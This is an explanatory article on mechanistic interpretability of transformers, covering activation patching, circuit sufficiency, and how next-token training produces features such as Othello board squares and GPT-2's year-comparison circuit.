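# Mechanistic explanations of abilities that pre-trained transformers acquire without being trained for them

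## What is an incidental capability, and what would explain one?

Large language models are neural networks that developers first train on a very large collection of documents. In this stage, called pre-training, the network learns to give a high probability to each next piece of text, given what came before. Almost all current models use an architecture called the transformer, introduced in 2017. Transformers acquire abilities such as translation, arithmetic and grammar, although nobody writes rules for these into them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues remarked in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that creators and users still discover new capabilities years after a large model has finished training.

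Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside these networks. Researchers try to identify which parts of a network produce an ability, and by what steps, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. An explanation is of scientific interest, and it would also let researchers predict whether the ability will work on unfamiliar inputs, whether other tasks use it, and whether the next model will have it.

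### One prompt through a transformer

A competent English model continues the prompt "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) made up a tiny mechanism for this completion as a teaching example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A real network would spread the computation over many more components, but the toy version shows where each step happens. The description of the architecture below follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

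A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose that "Nobel" and "Peace" are one token each. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called the embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at that token's position that every layer reads and adds its output to. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel between layers because it does no processing itself.

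Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. At position *i*, a head computes

$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices fixed by training. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. They come from comparing a "query" vector computed at position *i* with a "key" vector computed at each position *j*. So the weights determine where the head draws information from, and the two matrices determine what it copies. In the toy mechanism, one head in the first layer puts its weight on the immediately preceding token, and so copies "Nobel" into the stream at "Peace". Some head has to do this, because nothing else in a transformer carries information between positions.

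The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, multiplies the results by another matrix, and adds the output to the stream. The numbers that come out of the non-linear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons. One neuron in the toy's second layer becomes active only when the stream at "Peace" holds both words, and its output raises the score of "Prize".

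After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. During pre-training, the loss on each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9. Training adjusts all the matrices to reduce the average loss.

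Each part adds its output to the stream and the last step is linear, so every logit is a sum of contributions from the embedding, the individual heads and the MLPs (although a rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the sum a little). Researchers can therefore ask how much one head contributes to an answer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A circuit is a small subset of such parts, with the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. A feature is a property of the input, such as "the previous word is Nobel", that the model represents, usually as a direction in its activations.

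### Unintended, but by whom?

An incidental capability is an ability that a model shows although nobody designed a training example or a reward to teach it. Developers may expect a model to translate, but translation is still incidental if no one built the training set with it in mind. The boundary is not sharp. A model that learns to add from worked sums on the web that teachers wrote for children has learned incidentally. If the developer generates a million sums and mixes them into the training text, addition is no longer incidental in that model.

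A more serious ambiguity is that an ability can be unintended by the developers and still lower the training loss. For example, a model that compares years correctly will predict historical prose better, because a sentence about a war that began in 1732 has to give a later year for its end. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied this ability in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*

Other information inside a model does not help with the next token at all. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) informally define a feature of the text so far as "NTP-useless" (NTP for next-token prediction) if some optimal predictor of the next token does not compute it, and "NTP-useful" otherwise. One of their cases is a small transformer trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The legal next moves depend on the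 board, but at any given moment some squares make no difference to which moves are legal, so a perfect predictor could ignore them. The label applies to a feature at a particular point in a sequence, since a square that is irrelevant now may matter three moves later.

The two cases give different reasons to expect an ability to generalise. When an ability lowers the loss, training corrects its errors directly, but only on the kinds of text where those errors raised the loss. We should therefore expect a model to compare years accurately in sentences like those in history books. Whether it can also compare the weights of two parcels depends on how general its mechanism is, which the training objective does not determine. When a feature is useless for predicting the next token, training does not correct its errors directly. Rofin and colleagues expect such features, all else being equal, to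 be represented less well than useful ones. They use this to interpret earlier findings that the Othello network's representation of the board is fragile, especially in distinguishing boards that allow the same moves. A network can therefore play only legal moves while representing the board unreliably, so good next-token performance is weak evidence about how well it represents such features.

### Having a capability and passing a test

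Before explaining an ability, we have to establish that the model has it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) shows that this takes more than scoring the model on a benchmark. A single success proves little, because a program that picks every token at random will very occasionally produce any given correct answer. Failure also proves little, since rewording a prompt, or changing how the tokeniser splits it, can raise a model's score a great deal without changing the model.

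Even reliable success at a task may not show that a system has the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without error because he has seen these very vases before and memorised their labels. His success shows that he can recognise the vases, but it is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, a language model that is told to output 57 whatever the question, and is then asked for 23 + 34, gives the right answer without doing any addition.

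They propose that a model can do a task if, under some background conditions (a prompt format, a sampling method), its output is reliably correct across queries whenever that output is best explained by its being directed at the task. To check whether this is the best explanation, they suggest varying the input. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, while replacing "+" with "plus" should not. A model that follows the instruction to say 57 fails the first check. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, a more practical paper from 2026, likewise locates capability in a consistent pattern across groups of structurally similar test items, and treats a single failure as an observation that may reflect only ambiguous wording or a parsing fault.

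The same considerations give usable definitions of memorisation and generalisation. A model has memorised an answer if it reproduces an output tied to a particular input from its training data. It generalises if it gives right answers on inputs that were not in that data, using a computation that many inputs share. Many abilities fall between the two. BERT, an earlier language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence entails another, largely by applying crude rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer. The rules went beyond memorisation, but they were not the ability the tests were meant to measure. Hanna and colleagues also place GPT-2's year comparison somewhere between memorisation and generalisation.

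A claim of ability is hard to refute on this definition, because there may always be a prompt format that no one has tried. It is also hard to confirm from outputs alone, because different computations can give the same outputs on every input tested. Harding and Sharadin accept this and conclude that working out what a model is doing may require looking inside it and intervening on its representations.

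### From correlation to cause

A behavioural account describes what the model gets right and wrong, and under what conditions. For the prompt "Nobel Peace", it might report how often the model's top prediction is "Prize" and what happens when the capital letters are removed.

A correlational account adds facts about the model's internals. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from the model's activations. If a linear probe can predict from the residual stream at "Peace" whether the previous word was "Nobel", then that information is present there in an accessible form. But the model may not use it, and Hanna and colleagues call this the most important weakness of probing.

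Causal accounts depend on interventions. In an ablation, researchers remove or neutralise a part, for example by setting its output to zero, and see what the model loses. In activation patching, they run the model on an original prompt and a corrupted one, then replace a part's activation in one run with its value from the other. Copying values from the corrupted run into the original run ("noising") tests whether the part is necessary for the behaviour, while copying in the other direction ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

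In an invented numerical example of the toy mechanism, the logit of "Prize" minus the logit of a rival continuation, "talks", is +4 on "Nobel Peace" and −2 on two random words, "green table". The neuron accounts for the whole gap of 6 between these values, and it activates only when both "Nobel" and "Peace" are present.

| Part replaced | Logit difference after noising (unpatched: +4) | Logit difference after denoising (unpatched: −2) |
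|---|---|---|
| Output of the previous-token head | −2 | −2 |
| Embedding of "Peace" | −2 | −2 |
| Output of the neuron | −2 | +4 |

Noising finds all three parts, because removing any one of them deactivates the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, so denoising experiments alone would miss the other two parts. Restoring the head's output brings "Nobel" back into the stream but leaves "table" where "Peace" should be, so the neuron stays inactive. Restoring the neuron's output works because that value already contains the effect of everything before it.

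The pattern reverses when either of two parts is enough by itself. Noising one of them then changes nothing, because the other still produces the behavior. Real networks contain partial versions of this. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that take over when researchers disable the usual head, and cite work in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. With that much compensation, a head that normally adds 3 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.9.

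They also recommend logit differences over probabilities for this kind of work. The same change in logit difference can change the probability by very different amounts, depending on where it starts. In a choice between two tokens, a part that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the answer's probability from 50% to 88%, or from 98.2% to 99.8%.

### Necessary and sufficient circuits

The same two tests apply to a whole circuit. A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour persists when researchers replace every activation outside the circuit. It is necessary if the behaviour disappears when they replace only the circuit's activations. In practice, both are matters of degree. If the toy network retained a difference of +2.8 with only the circuit intact, the circuit would have recovered 4.8 of the original gap of 6, or 80%.

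Showing that a circuit is sufficient for a behavior means little unless the circuit is small, because the whole network is sufficient for everything it does. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. They add that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest circuit that would work.

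The result also depends on the values given to the rest of the network. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, tests sufficiency by setting everything outside the proposed circuit to zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that zeros and dataset averages both push activations far from any values the network could actually produce. A circuit might then fail the test because the network is in an abnormal state, not because the circuit is incomplete. Values taken from another real prompt disrupt the network less but give a narrower result. Swapping "The Louvre is in" for "The Colosseum is in" identifies the parts that process the landmark but misses the parts that register that the sentence is in English, since those do the same work in both runs. Patching results from one set of prompts do not by themselves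 show what happens on others.

### Three things to predict

This last limit is a problem because much of what people want from a mechanism is prediction beyond the tested prompts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories and universities, defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. Such predictions have three targets, and the "Nobel Peace" mechanism shows that they require different evidence.

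One kind of prediction concerns new inputs for the same task. The head in the toy example copies from the immediately preceding token, so the mechanism should still produce "Prize" when the two words are adjacent deep inside a long paragraph, and should fail when another word comes between them. The prediction of failure is the valuable one, because successes on the original prompt would not suggest it. It assumes that no other part of the network produces "Prize" when this head does not.

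An explanation can also be tested on new tasks. A head that copies the preceding token could serve many two-word phrases. If it does, disabling it should also make the model worse at predicting "Bridge" after "Golden Gate". Knowing the circuit for one phrase makes this plausible but does not establish it, because a different head might handle place names.

The third is new models, including later versions of the same model after further training. The circuit alone gives almost no basis for predicting that another network will contain a similar head and neuron. That prediction also requires the premise that training similar architectures on similar text tends to produce similar parts. Evidence for this premise has to come from comparing models or following one through training, because patching in a single finished network cannot provide it.

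For each target, it matters whether the claim was made before or after the result was known. Suppose a researcher disables the head, sees performance on "Golden Gate" drop, and then explains that the two phrases share a part. The explanation may well be true, but if performance had not dropped, the same researcher could have said that a backup head took over, so the result is only a weak test of the explanation. A prediction stated beforehand, with the outcome that would count against it, is a much harder test. Heimersheim and Nanda draw a related distinction between exploratory patching, which generates hypotheses about a circuit, and confirmatory patching, which checks an existing hypothesis. Confirmatory patching can still use only the original task, so a proposed circuit may pass without anyone having used it to predict anything new.

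Sharkey and colleagues treat prediction as an open problem. They hope interpretability could make it possible to predict how a model will behave in novel situations and which capabilities will arise during training or fine-tuning. They consider accurate prediction in new situations difficult, or "arguably impossible", without understanding a model's internals. They describe the strongest form of prediction as a mathematical proof about a model's behaviour on every input in a given distribution. By their account, researchers had produced such proofs only for toy cases by January 2025, such as accuracy bounds for a single-layer transformer on a synthetic task, and only with great difficulty. Inferring that a model lacks an ability because no one has found a mechanism for it is an even bolder step, since it requires a complete inventory of the network's parts.

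## Why does training on the next token produce abilities nobody asked for?

Trained transformers represent some features that are useless for predicting the next token, such as the state of Othello squares that don't affect which moves are legal. Rofin and colleagues explain this by studying the training process instead of the finished circuit. If a network computes something, some part of the training signal pushed its weights toward computing it, and they try to identify that part.

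### Where the training signal comes from

Training changes the weights $\theta$ in small steps that reduce the total loss $L = \sum_j L_j$, where $L_j$ is the loss on the prediction made at position *j*. The gradient $\nabla L$, which gives the direction of each step, lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Rofin and colleagues consider the residual stream $r$ at one position *i* and one layer. A feature there is a number, $\langle w, r \rangle$, which measures how far $r$ extends in some direction $w$.

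They then compute the gradient again with $r$ frozen. The predictions stay the same, but the gradient calculation treats $r$ as a constant, so no signal can reach the weights through it. If $\bar L_j$ is the loss with $r$ frozen, the full gradient splits into

$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla L_i - \nabla \bar L_i}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j>i} \left(\nabla L_j - \nabla \bar L_j\right)}_{\text{pre-cached}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla \bar L_j}_{\text{shared}}$$

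The split is exact because the frozen terms cancel. Positions before *i* contribute nothing to the middle term because they cannot attend to later positions, so their predictions do not depend on $r$.

Direct learning is the training signal that position *i* receives from predicting the next token. In the "Nobel Peace" example, it trains the model to encode at "Peace" that the previous word was "Nobel", since this raises the probability of "Prize". Pre-caching is the signal from later predictions that use position *i* through attention. In "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", the size of the number 1732 hardly helps to predict "to", but it helps to predict the digits after "17", so the loss there trains the model to store it.

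Circuit sharing covers every path that does not pass through $r$. These paths can still shape the feature, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Once training has built weights that register the previous word at "Peace", those weights also run at every other token, even where the previous word doesn't matter.

So a feature that is useless at one position can still come from the next-token objective, because it helps a prediction elsewhere in the text. Circuit sharing can only spread a feature that helps the immediate prediction at some position, whereas pre-caching can build one that never does, as long as a later layer at another position uses it. Many circuits with more than one layer of attention need such intermediate results, including the induction heads that a later section covers.

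### Blocking part of the signal

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) introduced the term pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* and contrasted it with a rival explanation they call breadcrumbs, in which the model computes only what helps with the current token, and that information happens to be useful at later positions too. To distinguish the two, they devised myopic training, which blocks the gradient from the loss at one position to the activations at earlier positions. A myopic model can still read earlier positions through attention, but training doesn't reward it for storing information there for later use.

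Wu and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task in which computing values for later positions helps. At each position the model receives a random number. With probability *p* it must output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it must output the current number. A two-layer model can do this by computing one sine at each position and adding them up later, although the sine of the current number never helps with the current answer. With *p* at 0.01, about 90% of these sines are never used. Ordinary training still reduced the loss (divided by *p*) to 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. In language models the size of GPT-2, they found much less pre-caching. It increased with model size and was no longer negligible in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

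Rofin and colleagues combine myopic training with "untied" training, which uses one set of weights before a chosen position and a separate set after it, so the two halves can't share circuits. They trained two-layer transformers on short sequences whose first ten tokens are drawn at random from a vocabulary of three. In the Majority task, the next ten tokens repeat whichever token was most frequent in the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat whichever token most often followed the token "A". No feature can improve prediction during the random half, so "the most frequent token so far" and "the preceding token is A" are both useless there.

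Probes read these features least reliably from models that were both myopic and untied. Allowing either pre-caching or circuit sharing made the features easier to read. All versions solved Majority, with accuracies between 0.96 and 1.00 on the first answer token. But on Conditioned Majority, the non-myopic models reached 0.99 or 1.00, while the myopic ones reached only 0.76, whether or not their weights were untied. This fits the circuit the task requires. A head in the first layer has to record at each position whether the preceding token was "A", so that a head in the second layer can collect the tokens that followed an "A". This information is not useful at the position where it is stored, so without pre-caching, nothing in training would produce it.

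### Useful and useless squares in Othello

Blocking a signal shows what a model cannot learn without it. It does not show how much each signal contributed in an ordinary model. For that, Rofin and colleagues train a model once and fit a probe to the finished network, which gives them the direction $w$. They then repeat the whole training run from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. At each step they measure how far the feature is from its final value,

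$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle w, r_\theta \rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*} \rangle\right)^2$$

where $\theta$ are the current weights and $\theta^*$ the final ones. The influence of a gradient component is the rate at which a step along it reduces $R$. A positive total over the run means that the component pushed the feature towards its final form.

They applied this to a six-layer transformer trained on about five million random games of Othello. They counted an occupied square as useful at a given point in the game if flipping its piece would change the set of legal moves. Probes were more accurate on useful squares than on useless ones at every layer, and the gap widened with depth. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each component's influence.

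| Component | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct influence is clearly positive for useful squares and indistinguishable from zero for useless ones, as the theory predicts. For useless squares, the interval midpoints sum to about 7.2, with about 6.4 from circuit sharing, 1.8 from pre-caching, and a slightly negative amount from direct influence. So the network seems to track a useless square mainly because the same weights track it when it is useful.

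These figures come from a single training run. To save computing time, Rofin and colleagues measured only the 16 central squares at every fourth move, and they call the results for individual squares quite noisy. The myopic model supports the overall result, since it never matched the ordinary model's performance and probes recovered much less of the board from it.

### From children's stories to Gemma

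Othello's exact rules determine which squares are useful. Language has no equivalent test, so Rofin and colleagues used indirect comparisons. They trained four-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The myopic models ended with a loss of 3.29, which means they gave the correct next token a probability of about 3.7% on (geometric) average. The ordinary models ended with a loss of 2.53, or about 8.0%.

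Syntax accounts for little of this difference. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model, and direct influence on these features was much larger than pre-cached influence. The exception among the features tested was a token's position in the original story, which the model had to infer because it saw only a 64-token extract. In the middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than direct learning did. This hints that pre-caching serves higher-level properties of a text, but one feature cannot explain the whole gap in loss. The gap is also surprisingly large compared with the weak effect that Wu and colleagues found in larger models, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why.

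Repeating the training of a large model is too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues used only the finished network. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of mostly inactive features. They removed one feature at one position and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later point. The score is

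$$Q(w) = \frac{\text{total change in predictions of later tokens}}{\text{change in the prediction of the next token}}$$

where the measure of change is the KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. A high $Q$ suggests that pre-caching maintains the feature, and a low $Q$ suggests direct learning.

Among 14,565 features, $Q$ ranged from 0.002 to over 13,000. A feature for the article "An" scored 0.011, and one for class and method definitions in code scored highest. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes. The natural logarithm of their scores had a standard deviation of 1.63, compared with 1.23 for other features. Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal text requires the model to store intermediate results, much as a parser does. This would explain the high scores but not the low ones. When they strengthened high-$Q$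 features, the model produced more code and punctuation, but they saw no such effect for low-$Q$ features. The feature categories are rough, since one language model wrote the feature descriptions and another sorted them.

### Looking ahead and planning

Researchers can often predict tokens several places ahead from a model's activations at the current position. If the model computed this information specifically to predict later tokens, features with high $Q$ should contribute most to these predictions. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps on Gemma's residual stream to predict tokens up to five places further on, then measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions the maps used. This alignment correlated negatively with $Q$ at every distance, so features that mainly affect the next token contributed more to the predictions than those that mainly affect later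 ones.

They regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. Neighbouring tokens depend on similar information, so whatever helps predict the next token also helps predict the one after it. A model partway through a recipe represents that the text is a recipe because this helps it predict the next token, and a probe can use the same information to guess later words. The result comes from one layer of one model, and a linear map would miss information stored in a more complicated form. Still, it shows that a successful probe for future tokens is poor evidence that the model is planning.

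Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, make the same point with a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task needs no planning. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to produce both that word and a context that leads up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes representations that a probe can read from sites that activation patching shows to be causally active.

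By this stricter standard, some planning does occur. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 activates features for "accountant", and these help it choose "an" over "a". Suppressing these features made "an" less likely. The ability was weaker in smaller versions of the model. In rhyming couplets, the larger models often chose a rhyme early, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that the models shaped the rest of the line to fit it.

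The "accountant" case is consistent with the Gemma result. Thinking of "accountant" early improves the prediction of the next token, "an", so direct learning can reinforce it. A plan that helps only ten words later would have to come from pre-caching or sharing. This may be one reason short-range planning appears first, although Hanna and Ameisen did not measure the gradient components. They instead suggest that planning is hard to learn and that models learn it only after simpler ways to reduce the loss run out.

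### Training on brackets and stacks

The gradient decomposition explains how weights built for one position come to serve another. A separate line of research asks whether weights built for one kind of data can serve another. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained small transformers on sequences that simple programs generate and that have no meaning. They used six kinds of data:

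- correctly nested brackets (called Dyck sequences)
- brackets that match but need not nest
- the contents of a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed
- exact copies of the input
- the input with repeated tokens removed (called Set)
- the successive states of a cellular automaton, a row of binary cells that update by a fixed rule

They then transferred the attention layers, the MLPs or the whole network to a new model, gave any remaining parts random weights, and fine-tuned everything on a task that the procedural data did not contain. Because the models were trained on each task directly, the experiments show which starting points make a skill easier to learn, not that the skill appears without such training.

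In the retrieval task, the model reads thirty pairs of markers and values, then sees one of the markers again and has to give its value. A model with random starting weights reached 11.3% accuracy after fine-tuning. The table shows the averages over ten runs for five kinds of procedural data.

| Procedural data | Whole network | MLPs only | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets (4 types) | 98.3% | 8.7% | 11.6% |
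| Stack | 55.2% | 7.1% | 98.9% |
| Copying | 18.8% | 7.0% | 99.0% |
| Removing repeats | 18.9% | 8.3% | 88.9% |
| Cellular automaton | 10.5% | 8.7% | 11.6% |

After training on copying, the attention layers contained nearly everything that retrieval needed, and transferring the other parts as well made retrieval worse. That makes sense, because copying also requires finding an earlier token and reproducing it. Training on nested brackets helped only when the whole network was transferred, so the useful structure is not always in one type of layer.

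Other tasks improved with other data. Addition rose from 59.1% to 87.8% after training on nested brackets of 16 types, and sorting rose from 82.7% to 98.7% after training on 8 types. Word prediction in TinyStories improved only slightly, from 40.2% to 41.6% at best. The wrong data could hurt performance, as when sorting fell to 21.3% after the whole network was taken from stack training. Shinnick and colleagues also combined attention layers from a model trained on Set with MLPs from one trained on the cellular automaton. The combined model did well on retrieval, both forms of addition and sorting, while each source model failed on at least one of these tasks.

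To test whether procedural training helps merely by giving the weights a convenient size, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Retrieval dropped from 98.9% to 17.2%, so the arrangement was essential to it. Sorting dropped only from 98.7% to 94.2%, which suggests that much of its gain came from the size of the weights.

The effect carries over to larger models and ordinary text. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In their main experiments, procedural data equal to 0.1–0.3% of the training text was enough to improve on standard pre-training. Models given a short procedural phase needed 55% of the usual data to reach the same loss on web text, and 67% on code. Transferring attention layers helped most with pure code, while transferring MLPs helped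 most with natural language. The MLP result is odd because many researchers think MLPs store facts, and the procedural data contained none.

A warm-up task can also improve abilities without noticeably lowering the loss. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) trained a 135-million-parameter model on the stack task before ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning. The model scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that require several dependent steps than a model trained without the stack phase, although their loss on ordinary text was about the same. Replacing the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed, left the model worse off than no warm-up. Moving the stack phase to after language pre-training removed the average gain. Abilities can therefore be hard to forecast from the loss alone, because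 they can depend on details of early training that are not reflected in the loss. None of these procedural studies traces the circuits responsible or applies the gradient decomposition, so the comparison with circuit sharing is only an analogy for now.

### Are direct features sturdier?

If these accounts are right, abilities built on features that help predict the immediate next token should be more reliable than those built on by-products. Training corrects a by-product only through its effect on another position, or by accident when it adjusts the shared weights for other reasons. By-products should therefore fail first on unusual inputs.

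The Othello gap is the best evidence so far. Rofin and colleagues predicted it from the theory and then found it, although Vafa and colleagues had already reported the fragility it explains. But the test measured how well probes read the board in ordinary games, not whether the model copes worse with strange positions when it has to rely on squares that are usually useless. The language experiments also did not rank abilities by the kind of signal that built them and compare how well they survived unfamiliar inputs. By-products may also last longer than the argument suggests. In the 2026 stack experiments by Shinnick and colleagues, the advantage persisted through billions of tokens of ordinary text, either because later training did not disturb the structure or because the structure also helped predict language.

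Testing the prediction properly in a large model would take two full training runs, because the influence measure is computed over the whole of training and the direction of a feature is unknown until the first run has finished. Saving every gradient component during the first run would avoid the second but take an enormous amount of storage. The score $Q(w)$ can be computed from the finished model alone, but it describes the balance of signals near the end of training, not how the feature arose. It also compares only direct learning with pre-caching and leaves out circuit sharing, which contributed most to the useless squares in Othello.

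## How does GPT-2 choose a year later than the one it is given?

GPT-2 small almost always continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues used this ability as a test case in 2023. The model was already old and is tiny by today's standards, but its size let them test every attention head and MLP separately. Other researchers have since re-examined the circuit they found with newer methods.

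### Scoring the answer

Each prompt fills a template with one of 120 nouns for things that have a duration ("war", "dynasty", "pilgrimage") and a start year from the twelfth to the eighteenth century. GPT-2's tokeniser splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so after the final "17" the model only has to choose a two-digit token. Some common years, such as 1700, are single tokens, so the token "17" is never followed by "00" in ordinary text. Hanna and colleagues therefore left those years out.

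They use two scores. Write $YY$ for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability that the model gives to the end year $y$. Then

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

Suppose a model gave these (invented) probabilities after the 1732 prompt:

| Next token | 25 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 38 | 45 | not a year |
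|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The valid years have a total probability of 0.80 and the invalid ones 0.10, so the probability difference is 0.70, or 70%. The cutoff sharpness is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06, or 6%. Cutoff sharpness is meant to detect a model that ignores the start year. A model that answered "99" to every prompt would have a probability difference of 100% but a cutoff sharpness of zero.

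On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. Its most likely answer was valid every time. A sharpness of about 6% is to be expected, because GPT-2 spreads most of its probability over the 15 or 20 years after the start year, which leaves only about 5% for each. Later years get less probability, presumably because few wars or pilgrimages in the training text lasted longer.

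Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences over probabilities for patching experiments. But the year task has many right and many wrong answers, and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that a logit difference can compare only one right answer with one wrong one. The probability score has remained in use, for example in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which uses it to follow the ability through training.

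### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's output everywhere at once. Replacing the output of MLP 10, for example, changes the final logits directly and also changes the input to the heads and MLP in layer 11, GPT-2's last layer (numbering starts at 0). A drop in performance could come from either effect, and path patching separates them. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed it into a formal method for testing claims about where in a network a behaviour is located.

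The method needs a second prompt to supply the replacement values. Hanna and colleagues change the last two digits of the start year to 01, which gives "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". Now 02 to 32 are valid answers too. If a component that normally raises the probability of years after 1732 runs on the 01 prompt instead, it will raise the probability of years that are too early for the original prompt.

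To test the direct route from MLP 10 to the logits, they proceed as follows:

1. Run GPT-2 on both prompts and save the output of MLP 10 on the 01 prompt.
2. Run the 1732 prompt again, and let layer 11 receive the normal output of MLP 10.
3. When the model adds up all the contributions to the final residual stream, replace only the contribution from MLP 10 with the saved one.
4. Compute the probability difference and compare it with the unpatched value.

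The same method tests longer routes. To test whether layer 10's attention heads matter because of what they supply to MLP 10, the researchers recompute MLP 10 using the heads' 01 outputs but keep its other inputs unchanged. They then send the altered result to the logits, to MLP 11, or to both.

### From the start year to the answer

Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using 490 prompts. They first patched the direct route to the logits from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs at the final position. The largest effects came from MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 and head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9). But an MLP receives input only from its own position, so something has to bring the "32" to the end of the prompt before these MLPs can use it.

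Patching the paths into the MLPs revealed the circuit. MLP 11 depends mostly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10, and MLP 10 depends on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 depends on MLP 8 and attention head 9.1. MLP 8 depends on six heads in layers 5 to 8: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. From the final position, the heads in the circuit attend to the "32", the last two digits of the given year.

The logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, shows what each part contributes. It multiplies the output of one component by the matrix that normally converts the final residual stream into logits, which shows which tokens would score highest if that component alone determined the answer. For the heads, the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary was the start year itself. The heads are better understood as marking the residual stream with the year that later parts need than as producing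 the answer 32, which would be wrong.

MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year. MLP 11 does this too, but only for about the next 50 years. MLP 8 shows no such step between earlier and later years. Path patching suggests this is because its output affects the prediction mainly through the later MLPs.

| Component | Fall in performance, direct route patched | Fall in performance, routes through later MLPs patched |
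|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

The logit lens skips the layer normalisation that comes before the real logits, which could distort its results. The researchers therefore repeated the neuron-level analysis described below by patching direct routes and comparing the resulting logits. They found the same patterns, differing only in size.

They then tested the whole circuit by letting information about 1732 through only along the circuit's connections and giving the rest of the network the 01 prompt. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's score, and the cutoff sharpness rose to 8%. When they gave the circuit the 01 prompt and the rest of the network the 1732 prompt, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. A negative score is expected here because a circuit that runs on 1701 raises the probability of years soon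 after 1701, most of which come before 1732.

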